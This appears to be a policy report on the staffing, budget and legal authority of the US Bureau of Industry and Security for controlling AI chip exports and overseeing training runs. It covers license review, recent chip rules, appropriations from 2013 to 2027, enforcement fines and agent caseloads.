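# Staffing and Budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security as a Limit on Overseeing AI Compute

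## What the bureau does and what overseeing AI compute involves

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as radars and advanced semiconductors. BIS decides which foreign buyers may receive the chips that train and run AI models. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a license that BIS usually refuses, and it investigates people who ship without permission. Congress funded 585 positions for all of the bureau's work in fiscal year 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

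BIS draws most of its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An earlier export statute lapsed in August 2001, and presidents kept its rules in force by executive order until ECRA replaced it, according to BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025). Under ECRA, the bureau may regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which goods already abroad pass to a new user or use within the same country. It may list controlled items and require licenses for them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on chip sales to China, also cites a power to take "any other action necessary to carry out ECRA" that no law forbids. Some of the bureau's authority does not depend on a shipment. BIS told GAO that it may control certain activities of US persons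 wherever they are, such as consulting or transport services.

Within BIS, Export Administration writes the rules and reviews license applications, with a staff of engineers and analysts. Export Enforcement employs special agents, who are criminal investigators with law enforcement powers, as well as analysts who look for suspicious foreign buyers and export control officers who inspect buyers abroad. The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS), which dates from fiscal 2022, deals with technology entering the country rather than exports. Under Executive Order 13873, it can restrict or ban technology from foreign adversaries in American supply chains.

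### One shipment of AI servers

Suppose a US manufacturer sells servers full of advanced AI chips to a Malaysian data center company. Since November 2026 such a sale has needed a license, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. *Part 750*, BIS's regulation on license processing, gives a licensing officer nine days from when BIS enters the application in its processing system. In that time the officer must check that the manufacturer has classified the servers correctly, ask for anything missing, and either decide the case or send it to other departments. The bureau reviews the item, its declared use, the reliability of every party and any available intelligence.

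The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Defense is mainly concerned with national security and regional stability, Energy with nuclear proliferation, and State with a wider range of issues, including missiles, terrorism and sanctions. BIS controls chips partly for regional stability, so Defense and State have the most direct interest in the Malaysian sale. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that sends no reasoned answer in that time is treated as having no objection. A shortage of reviewers outside BIS can therefore let a shipment through rather than delay it.

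If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides the case within 14 days, a figure that BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* page describes as an average. A department that objects has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. A department that still objects then has 5 more days to appeal to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, which also votes within 11 days, and a final 5 days to take the case to the President. With the 9 and 30 days at the start, the total is 90 days, the legal limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President. Cases can take longer because the count excludes time spent waiting for the applicant's answers and usually excludes pre-license checks, in which officials establish whether the foreign buyer is genuine.

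The departments do not automatically see the same file. GAO found that BIS processes applications in an unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified Defense Department system. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website, which only a few people at Defense and Energy can open. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial to trigger the dispute process, where BIS shares additional information with all the departments. Poor tools waste staff time in this way, and hiring more licensing officers would not fix that.

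If BIS approves the sale, the license covers only the items, use and parties in the application, and a false statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue. The manufacturer must tell the Malaysian company which conditions apply. It then ships the servers, and BIS may later carry out a post-shipment verification to confirm that the buyer has them and uses them as declared. Pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications are both called end-use checks.

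A failed check can become evidence in a criminal case. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with using a California company, ALX Solutions, to send AI chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The company had failed an end-use check in Singapore, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of chip enforcement by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS can impose civil penalties itself, but it needs the Justice Department to prosecute.

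### The AI chip rules now in force

BIS greatly expanded its license requirements for AI chips in October 2022, mainly targeting China. In January 2025 it added the AI Diffusion Rule, or *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up worldwide chip licensing and put a new control on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. In guidance on May 31, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that license requirements predating the rule still applied to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate.

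On January 15, 2026, the bureau moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. An independent US laboratory must test each shipment, or at least a sample of it, and exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The bureau expected about 100 more license applications a year as a result.

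The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips going anywhere abroad if the seller knows they will be used in a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. Reaching that threshold takes more than 570 of the chips covered by the January rule, which are each rated below 21,000. Linked data centers count together, and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule,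 including the control on model weights.

In its press release, BIS (2026) described the text of this rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The release doesn't explain why BIS did not write the rule itself, so it is weak evidence about whether the bureau had the staff to do so.

### Tracking chips and overseeing training runs

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, together with the chips that supply it. Overseeing it involves two easily confused jobs. One is tracking chips, including who buys them, where they go and who rents them, and the other is overseeing training runs, which requires knowing who is training which model, at what scale and with what safeguards. A training run is the computation, often weeks or months long, that produces a model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations,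 or FLOP, that it uses.

Tracking servers and overseeing training runs require different evidence. An inspector can check a server's invoice, shipping record and address, and can count the servers in a room. Looking at the machines reveals almost nothing about a training run, so someone has to read and understand the developer's records or usage logs.

BIS has a standing mandate for most of the tracking, but its authority over rentals is weaker. In a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, the bureau concluded that providing computing power over a network is not subject to its export regulations. A Chinese company could therefore use a data center in a third country to rent chips that it could not have bought. The November 2026 rule narrows this position but does not fully reverse it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*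 (2026). The new license requirement applies to the chips, and the rental matters only as their end use. The requirement does not cover computing power below the threshold. It also does not cover chips that never leave the United States, because it applies only to an export, a reexport or a transfer abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Morrison Foerster, the bill would extend ECRA to remote access by foreign persons where that access poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

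For training runs the mandate is thin. An American company that trains a model on its own chips in an American data center exports nothing by doing so. ECRA's licensing power over exports gives BIS no general authority to make the company ask permission, or to set safeguards for the run. What BIS does have touches domestic training only from the side:

- The regulations treat some releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals as needing a license, even when the release happens inside the United States. A developer with foreign staff may meet this rule, but it concerns who sees the technology and not how the developer trains.
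- BIS can restrict some activities of Americans who support training elsewhere. In May 2025 it issued a policy statement on AI model training in specific countries.
- License conditions can follow exported chips. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese data center that rents out its chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to users the license does not disclose, unless BIS authorizes it.
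- The Defense Production Act lets BIS survey companies about the health of the defense industrial base, and in 2024 the bureau proposed to make developers report large training runs.
- OICTS can act against a foreign adversary's technology in a US data center. It has no comparable hold on an American developer using American or allied equipment.

The condition on model weights comes closest to oversight of training, and it applies to buyers abroad who accepted it in exchange for chips. BIS would still need a way to find out what those buyers trained. An agency overseeing domestic training runs would need new legal authority before it needed new staff, and a larger BIS budget would not provide that authority.

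### Other duties that compete for staff

Chips are one of many areas the bureau works on. Congress, the White House and events abroad have all added to its workload since 2020.

- Russia: the United States widened its export controls after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. BIS used emergency money from Congress to create 57 temporary positions and, GAO found, later moved 56 of them into permanent posts.
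- Firearms: in March 2020 the State Department handed BIS the licensing of certain firearms, ammunition and optical sights. BIS later tightened the rules on civilian guns and then largely reversed itself in September 2025, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), another law firm's review, records. Each change meant fresh rule-writing.
- Connected vehicles: OICTS enforces a ban on foreign adversaries' software in US passenger vehicles from model year 2027, and on their connected hardware from model year 2030.
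- Tariff investigations: under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, Export Administration studies whether imports threaten national security, and the President can impose tariffs on the strength of its findings. The under secretary who heads the bureau, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that BIS had launched more than a dozen such investigations.

Export Administration also reviews foreign investments in US companies, runs the system that puts defense contracts ahead of civilian orders, and handles inspections under nonproliferation treaties. Export Enforcement polices a law against American participation in certain foreign boycotts. BIS has also listed plans for a program to collect notifications of American investments in China.

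Some of these duties take more staff time away from chips than others. OICTS handles connected vehicles, and its staff never reviewed chip exports. The Russia work takes more away, since the same special agents look for both smuggled processors and parts on their way to Russian weapons factories. The effect of Section 232 work is harder to judge. It shares a unit and managers with chip licensing, but a specialist in copper imports could not simply switch to reviewing AI servers. In its 2026 budget request, BIS planned a "leaner organization" in Export Administration that would concentrate on sensitive technologies while expanding the tariff investigations.

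### How to test an agency's capacity

Kessler told the committee in July 2026 that "our enforcement resources are spread too thin." Counts of cases or staff are not enough to test that claim. BIS figures obtained by GAO show that license applications rose 53 percent, from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. But the figures did not include how long an application takes or how many people work on it. Reviewing one cluster of AI servers whose ownership is unclear may take more work than a thousand routine renewals. BIS last assessed its workload across the whole bureau in 2016. GAO asked for the model behind a newer estimate, but the material it received did not include the model.

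The number of staff needed equals the number of tasks in a year times the hours each one takes, divided by the hours one person can work in a year. For AI compute, these inputs are hard to estimate. They depend on how many licenses, checks, investigations and training runs would need attention, and how long each would take. The hours must also be split among engineers, investigators and machine-learning specialists, who often cannot do each other's work. A full estimate would also include how much of the work software or outside auditors could take over, and what it would cost to hire and keep the staff still needed.

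## Reading the bureau's budget: what it has, asks for and gets

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026. The President had requested $303 million. A request is the amount the administration would like to spend. House and Senate committees then write their own bills, and BIS receives the enacted level, which is the amount in the final law.

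Staff counts also need careful reading. Congress funded 585 positions for fiscal 2024, but 52 were vacant at the end of that year, leaving BIS with about 533 people at work. GAO found that the vacancies were spread evenly across Export Administration, Export Enforcement and the supply-chain office, OICTS. Budget documents also count full-time equivalents, each equal to one year of full-time work. The 830 positions in the 2026 request came to 768 full-time equivalents, because people hired partway through a year count only for the months they work.

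The bureau's spending in a given year can also differ from what Congress appropriated for that year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, the bureau committed $200.3 million in fiscal 2024, more than the $191 million Congress had appropriated. It had also carried over $10.3 million from earlier years. Less than $1 million expired unused, so the bureau had no trouble spending what it received.

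### Growth since 2013

BIS's funding grew by $97 million, or 104 percent, between fiscal 2013 and 2024. After adjusting for inflation, the increase was 52 percent. The 104 percent figure slightly overstates the trend because Congress canceled $8.2 million of the bureau's money in 2013, which lowered the starting point. With that sum added back, funding grew by about 87 percent before adjusting for inflation.

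Most of the increase, $58 million by GAO's count, came in fiscal 2022 and 2023 and included $22 million in emergency funds for Ukraine. BIS spent this money mainly on export controls against Russia and on setting up OICTS, which doesn't handle chip exports. OICTS received 104 of the 182 positions BIS gained over the whole period.

| Part of BIS | Positions, 2013 | Positions, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 217 | 218 |
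| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| Management, including OICTS from 2022 | 15 | 120 |
| Total | 403 | 585 |

Export Administration gained one position in eleven years. It may have lost capacity in that time if experienced licensing officers left, which a count of positions would not show.

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, the first month of fiscal 2023. Its funding was $191 million that year and stayed at that level in fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). Inflation therefore reduced what the bureau could buy over the first three years of the chip controls.

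### Requests and outcomes, 2024 to 2027

The Trump administration measured its first request, for 2026, against the $191 million enacted for 2024.

| Fiscal year | Stage | BIS funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Enacted | $191 million, 585 positions |
| 2025 | Enacted | $191 million, including a disputed $20 million |
| 2026 | Request | $303 million, 830 positions |
| 2026 | House committee bill | $303 million |
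| 2026 | Senate committee bill | $211 million |
| 2026 | Enacted | $235 million |
| 2027 | Request | $450 million, 1,077 positions |
| 2027 | House committee bill | $450 million |
| 2027 | Senate committee draft | $414.2 million |
| 2027 | Enacted | No full-year law by early December 2026 |

For 2026 the administration requested an extra $112 million for BIS. Of that, $106 million would have paid for 226 new positions in Export Enforcement, and the other $6 million for 19 engineers in Export Administration. The House Appropriations Committee included the full amount in its bill (*House Report 119-272*), while the Senate committee proposed an increase of $20 million. President Trump signed the final law on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. It gave BIS $44 million more than in 2024, or 39 percent of the increase the administration had requested.

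Most of the new money seems to have gone to enforcement. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in 2026. In 2024 it had $86 million and 247 positions. If BIS counted the unit the same way in both years, enforcement received about four-fifths of the new money and gained 52 positions, far fewer than the 226 requested.

The 2027 request would nearly double the bureau's 2026 funding. Enforcement would grow to $301 million and 669 positions. According to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, the request covers 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases, and 38 engineers to support enforcement. Kessler also described a further $20 million for Section 232 tariff investigations. Export controls would therefore get less than the full $215 million increase, and much of their share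 would go toward controlling goods other than chips.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill provides the full $450 million requested for BIS. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) prepared a draft, dated November 12, for markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The draft gives BIS $414,189,000, which is $179 million above 2026 and almost exactly the increase that Kessler sought for enforcement alone. The text of the draft does not divide the money among the bureau's offices, so the match may be a coincidence.

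Neither figure is law. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, and a stopgap law (a continuing resolution) keeps the government open through December 11. The House cleared it on September 1 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). On November 30, neither chamber had finished the twelve annual spending bills (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. The administration reportedly suggested March 31.

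A stopgap normally continues existing funding levels, so unless Congress has made an exception for BIS, the bureau is running at a rate of about $235 million a year. That is the figure to use in judging its capacity in December 2026, because the $414 million and $450 million are amounts Congress may provide later.

### The disputed $20 million in 2025

Some sources give BIS's 2025 funding as $191 million and others as $171 million. The $20 million difference is money that Congress designated as an emergency requirement when it set the 2024 level. Emergency money does not count against the legal limits on annual spending in the usual way, so Congress could provide it without finding the same sum elsewhere.

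In March 2025 Congress passed a law that continued most 2024 funding, including the emergency money, through the rest of fiscal 2025. Section 1110 of the law made the emergency money available only if the President also designated "all such amounts" as emergencies. On March 24 President Trump designated 16 of the sums and refused the other 11, which together were worth nearly $3 billion. The White House's *Presidential Designation of Funding as an Emergency Requirement* (2025) lists the 16 accounts he accepted, and BIS is not among them. The President attributed the rejected spending to a 2023 side deal for evading the spending caps. His budget director, Russell Vought, wrote in an attached memo that none of the money was truly for emergencies, including the part he recommended releasing.

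Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, said BIS would receive $171 million, a cut of 10.5 percent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could See 10.5% Funding Cut in FY 2025, Senator Says* (2025). Six Democratic senators put the cut at 12 percent in a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Both percentages describe the same $20 million cut, which is 10.5 percent of $191 million and just under 12 percent of $171 million.

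The six senators called the decision illegal because they read the law as requiring the President to designate either every emergency sum or none. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) also challenged the partial designation in a letter to Vought the next day. The word "all" supports the senators' reading, but winning the argument would not necessarily have helped BIS, because the President could then have designated none of the sums.

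Congress enacted $191 million for BIS for 2025, but BIS could use only $171 million unless the White House later released the rest. In August 2025 the Congressional Research Service still described the emergency designation as partial, but its tables show $191 million because it counts emergency money whether or not the administration agreed to release it. BIS avoids the problem in its 2026 request by comparing 2026 with 2024.

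The bureau's budget growth rates depend on the baseline used. The House's $303 million for 2026 was 59 percent above the enacted 2025 level. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) described the same bill as a $132 million increase from $171 million, which is a rise of 77 percent. The $235 million that Congress finally enacted was 23 percent above the enacted 2025 level and 37 percent above $171 million.

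### Why Congress trims the requests

BIS shares a spending bill with the rest of the Commerce Department, the Justice Department, NASA, the National Science Foundation and several smaller agencies. The committee that writes the bill works within a fixed total, so more money for BIS means less for something else. The 2026 law provided $82.6 billion for the whole group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). BIS received less than 0.3 percent of that amount.

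The administration made room for BIS in its requests by proposing deep cuts elsewhere. For 2026 it proposed cutting NASA from $24.8 billion to $18.8 billion and the National Science Foundation from $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion. The Senate committee rejected nearly all of those cuts and, in the same bill, gave BIS $211 million instead of $303 million. The administration proposed cuts again for 2027, taking $5.6 billion from NASA and $4.8 billion from the science foundation. The Senate's draft would give NASA $24.9 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The committee also set aside substantial extra money for the 2030 Census, which it called a constitutional obligation in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

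The shared total doesn't fully explain the result, though. The $92 million that the Senate committee withheld from BIS in 2026 was about 0.1 percent of its bill, and a committee that gave BIS higher priority could have found the money. The House committee did so for both 2026 and 2027, even though its 2027 total was $670 million below the 2026 level, according to the committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* summary.

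Members of both parties support BIS. The Republican-led House committee backed both requests in full. The six Democratic senators protested the loss of the $20 million, pointing out that BIS did its work for less than a sixth of the price of a Patriot missile battery, and asked the White House what staff cuts it planned. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter urging the leaders of both appropriations committees to fund the $215 million increase for 2027.

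Some lawmakers have also looked for cheaper ways to find smugglers. In July 2025 the Senate committee endorsed a plan to urge BIS to pay people who report illegal exports of advanced chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). BIS's annual appropriation already lets it pay informers rewards.

The bureau has lacked a detailed case for its numbers. Its last bureau-wide staffing plan, from 2016, estimated how often staff did each task and how long it took, and recommended growth for fiscal 2018 through 2022. But GAO found no mention of the plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials could not say whether anyone had used it since then, because the employees associated with it had left. They said an unpredictable budget and the focus on emergency money for Ukraine discouraged them from forecasting more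 than a year ahead.

BIS did not give GAO the model behind its newer estimate, from March 2024, or document how it arrived at the number of positions in its annual requests. The exception was OICTS, for which the Commerce Department had hired a contractor to estimate the workload and staffing needs. The two units that handle chip exports had no equivalent. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term workforce plan.

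The 2026 request gives only thin reasoning for its staffing numbers. BIS justified 193 new agents as the number that would bring cases per agent down to the level of the FBI's export investigators. It requested 19 new engineers to keep the ratio of technical staff to criminal investigators similar as the number of investigators grew. Export Administration had 33 technical staff supporting about 150 investigators, which BIS described as one to five. But 19 would have been too few. With the new hires, 52 technical staff would have supported about 343 investigators, or one for every 6.6. Keeping one for every five would have taken about 36 new engineers.

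The missing plan makes the request easier to trim, because a committee cannot see which task would go undone if it funded only half the positions. However, no committee has cited this as its reason for offering less, and the House committee approved full funding without a plan. A better plan would strengthen BIS's case in a close contest for money, but BIS would still be competing with NASA and the Census Bureau.

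Late budgets also leave BIS less time to use new money. If Congress enacts $414 million for 2027 at the end of March, BIS will have six months to use a full year's increase. Until the budget passes, it cannot safely recruit hundreds of agents, because the money may not come. The Senate draft would ease the problem by setting no deadline for spending $94 million, but most of the money would still be available only until the fiscal year ends.

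### Whether fines would repay the cost

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through higher fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The department requested nearly $152 million to add 290 agents and 23 support specialists. To cover that, each new agent would have to bring in about $524,000 a year in penalties that BIS would not otherwise collect.

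The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported in its 2026 budget request that each agent had generated, on average, over $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. That average depends heavily on a few very large cases, including two that BIS names: $1.19 billion from the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE and $300 million from the disk-drive maker Seagate.

Even these two cases don't account for the figure. If BIS had only 100 agents in each year from 2012 to 2024, fewer than the roughly 150 it has now, a yearly average of $3.3 million per agent would mean about $4.3 billion in total penalties. ZTE and Seagate would make up about a third of that, or $1.1 million of the average. BIS does not list the cases behind the rest. It may be counting penalties that other agencies imposed in joint investigations, which would make the average a poor guide to what BIS agents bring in by themselves.

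By contrast, in fiscal 2024, an ordinary year, BIS imposed a little over $6.5 million in civil penalties and nearly $5 million in criminal fines. That is about $11.5 million in total, or roughly $77,000 per agent, while Export Enforcement cost $86 million that year. Even with nearly $3 million in forfeited property and over $15 million in restitution (compensation for victims), the total covers only about a third of the cost.

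Penalties then rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler, nearly four times what Export Enforcement cost in 2024. His 2024 figure is higher than the one in the budget request, perhaps because he used calendar years or counted different penalties. In July 2026, he said that administrative penalties for that year were already double those of 2025.

So Lutnick's claim would have been badly wrong in 2024 and right in 2025. Large settlements explain much of the change. Kessler named three from the preceding year: $252 million from Applied Materials, $95 million from Cadence Design Systems and $36 million from Bosch. BIS reached them with far fewer agents than it wants, which suggests that its choice of cases and willingness to seek large penalties matter at least as much as the number of agents.

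Lutnick's claim is about additional agents, so an average over existing agents cannot settle it. BIS argues that overloaded agents leave many potential violations unexamined, so more agents would make large penalties more frequent. That is plausible while there is a backlog of serious cases. But agents probably pursue the most promising cases first, and only a limited number of companies could pay $250 million. The smugglers who matter most for AI chips often work through small trading firms, which may have nothing left to fine. Successful enforcement should also deter violations, which would reduce revenue.

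The fines would not fund the bureau either. Federal law generally requires agencies to deposit the money they receive in the Treasury unless Congress makes an exception, so civil penalties go to the government's general fund. Criminal fines generally go to the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for compensation and services for victims. The Senate's 2027 draft lets BIS keep payments for materials or services it provides, but makes no such exception for penalties. The Patent and Trademark Office, in the same spending bill, covers its entire budget of about $5 billion from user fees. BIS has no comparable income, so even in a record year for penalties it would need Congress to appropriate the money for every agent's salary.

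The claim is therefore best read as applying to the federal government as a whole, which might see a net gain if the large settlements continued. It is a weak basis for deciding how many enforcement staff the bureau needs, because a check that stops a shipment of AI servers before it leaves port may produce no fine.

### Estimating what BIS spends on AI chips

BIS's budget does not show how much the bureau spends on overseeing AI chips. The budget has three main parts: Export Administration, Export Enforcement, and management, which includes OICTS. A second table in the 2026 request divides the defense-related work further by type, such as overseas enforcement, technology evaluation and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and chips fall under several of these categories. The table's total of $239.2 million is the defense-related share of the $303 million request. Its closeness to the $235 million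 that Congress later enacted is a coincidence.

The staff who handle chips also handle other goods, and BIS pays for all of that work from the same lines. A better estimate would start with the hours that each group of staff spends on chips:

*Spending on chips = the sum, over all groups of staff, of each group's budget × the share of its hours spent on chips*

The 2024 budget gives a rough range for spending on AI chip work. Export Enforcement received $86 million and Export Administration $74 million, or $160 million together. If their staff spent between a tenth and half of their time on AI chips, that work cost between about $16 million and $80 million. Half is surely too high for Export Administration, given its other duties. The calculation leaves out management spending, some of which supports chip work, but including all of it would wrongly count OICTS.

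BIS could narrow this range from records it already has. License applications identify the goods, so the bureau could pick out the applications for advanced chips and measure how long officers and engineers spent on them. It could also sort investigations and overseas checks by product. It would need to count hours as well as files, because a small number of applications could take up a much larger share of officers' time. The 100 or so extra applications a year that it expected from the January 2026 rule are less than 0.3 percent of the number it processed in 2023.

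## Investigating illegal chip exports: agents and caseloads

Most of the new positions the administration requested for BIS in 2026 and 2027 are for special agents. BIS argues that each of its agents carries two to four times as many cases as an agent at the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the Department of Homeland Security's investigative arm.

### From the first lead to criminal charges

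On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment over AI servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. The defendants are a co-founder of the US manufacturer Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. They allegedly conspired to send the servers on to China without a license, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. No court has yet tested the allegations. The reporters Singh, Freifeld and Nellis noted that Supermicro is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS agents "helped obtain" the indictment.

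Leads in such cases come from end-use checks, cargo that officials detain at ports, and whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement who first suspected the server sales, but the manufacturer's compliance staff had doubts, and they held some shipments and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Prosecutors say two of the defendants worked to get the holds lifted. Company records of holds and audits are valuable to an agent because they show which orders caused concern and who overruled it.

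An agent who opens a case has to establish what left the country, where it went, who paid and what the seller knew. BIS can order a company to preserve documents, issue administrative subpoenas and ask to interview staff, and investigators sometimes copy whole computer systems. In the server case, prosecutors cite encrypted messages between the defendants, payments through New York financial institutions and surveillance footage. The Commerce Department also arranged to inspect the buyer's servers in December 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants tried to mislead the inspectors, as they had misled company auditors in August, and are using those attempts as evidence.

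The agent also needs an engineer's help, because a case exists only if the goods required a license for their destination on the day they shipped. Agents usually have to request that finding, called a license determination, from Export Administration in Washington. For an AI server, the engineer identifies the chips inside and compares their performance with the limits in force on the shipping date. The server case involves Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200. BIS has been more willing to license H200 sales to China since January 2026, but that does not excuse earlier shipments without a license. Investigators use the engineers' findings to obtain warrants and file charges, and the engineers may later testify.

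BIS had 33 technical staff for this work in mid-2025, about one for every 100 open cases. A slow answer from one of them can delay an agent who has everything else ready. Gregory Dunlap, who ran the bureau's Los Angeles field office until May 2025, said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement, Former Senior BIS Agent* that putting such experts inside the enforcement unit would speed up investigations.

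Prosecutors usually join before the evidence is complete. BIS can bring a civil case without proving that the company meant to break the law, but a criminal case requires evidence of willful or knowing misconduct. Civil and criminal cases often run at the same time. The FBI, BIS and the Justice Department's National Security Division all investigated the server sales. A grand jury indictment was filed under seal on March 17, which allowed agents to arrest two of the defendants before the charges became public. The department says the third is still a fugitive. The main charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

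In the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, BIS handed over the lead earlier. BIS opened the case in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead. The investigation was still open in mid-November 2026, at least 22 months after it began.

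| Case | Start of alleged conduct or investigation | First public charges | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Conduct from October 2022 | August 2025 | About $1 million from one Chinese company, plus other payments |
| Janford Realtor | Conduct from September 2023 | November 2025 | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Conduct from 2023 | December 2025 | At least $160 million in chips |
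| Supermicro servers | Conduct from 2024 | March 2026 | $2.5 billion in purchases, at least $510 million allegedly diverted in weeks |
| Megaspeed | Investigation from 2024 | None by mid-November 2026 | Not public |

In the four charged cases, charges came about two to three years after the alleged conduct began. Investigators worked for only part of that time. In Operation Gatekeeper, which broke up a smuggling network, BIS seized a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, and an undercover agent later visited a New Jersey warehouse, CyberScoop reported. The network had been operating for more than a year before the seizure, but one defendant signed a plea agreement that October, eight months after it. A case can therefore move quickly once agents have seized goods.

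Delay can also end a case, because the government generally has only five years to act on an export violation. David Peters, the assistant secretary who runs Export Enforcement, supports extending that to ten, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026). A longer limit would save some cases that a small staff cannot reach in time, but it would not stop current illegal chip shipments.

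### The caseload calculation

In its 2026 budget request, published in mid-2025, BIS reported about 150 criminal investigators with an average of 23 cases each. Elsewhere in the request, it gave figures of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent, without explaining the difference. FBI and HSI agents working on comparable export matters typically have 6 to 10 cases.

BIS had 150 agents with an average of 23 cases each, or about 3,450 cases in total. It said that 193 more agents would bring the average down to between 6 and 10. With 343 agents, the average would have been 10.1, barely reaching the top of that range. An average of 6 would have required 575 agents, 425 more than BIS had. If the correct starting average is 26, the total was 3,900 cases, and the 193 new agents would have left each agent with more than 11.

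For 2027 the administration requested 290 more agents. Added to the 150 counted in 2025, they would make 440 agents with 7.8 cases each. However, some of the new agents may not work on domestic cases. The 290 agents, 57 people for leads and prosecutions and 23 support specialists that Roll Call reported account for all 370 new enforcement positions. The 40 new officers BIS wants to post abroad are therefore probably among the 290, which would leave 250 new agents for domestic investigations.

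| Agents | Cases each, from a total of 3,450 | Cases each, from a total of 3,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (mid-2025 count) | 23.0 | 26.0 |
| 343 (193 more, the 2026 request) | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| 400 (250 more, the 2027 request without overseas posts) | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| 440 (290 more, the full 2027 request) | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| 575 (425 more) | 6.0 | 6.8 |

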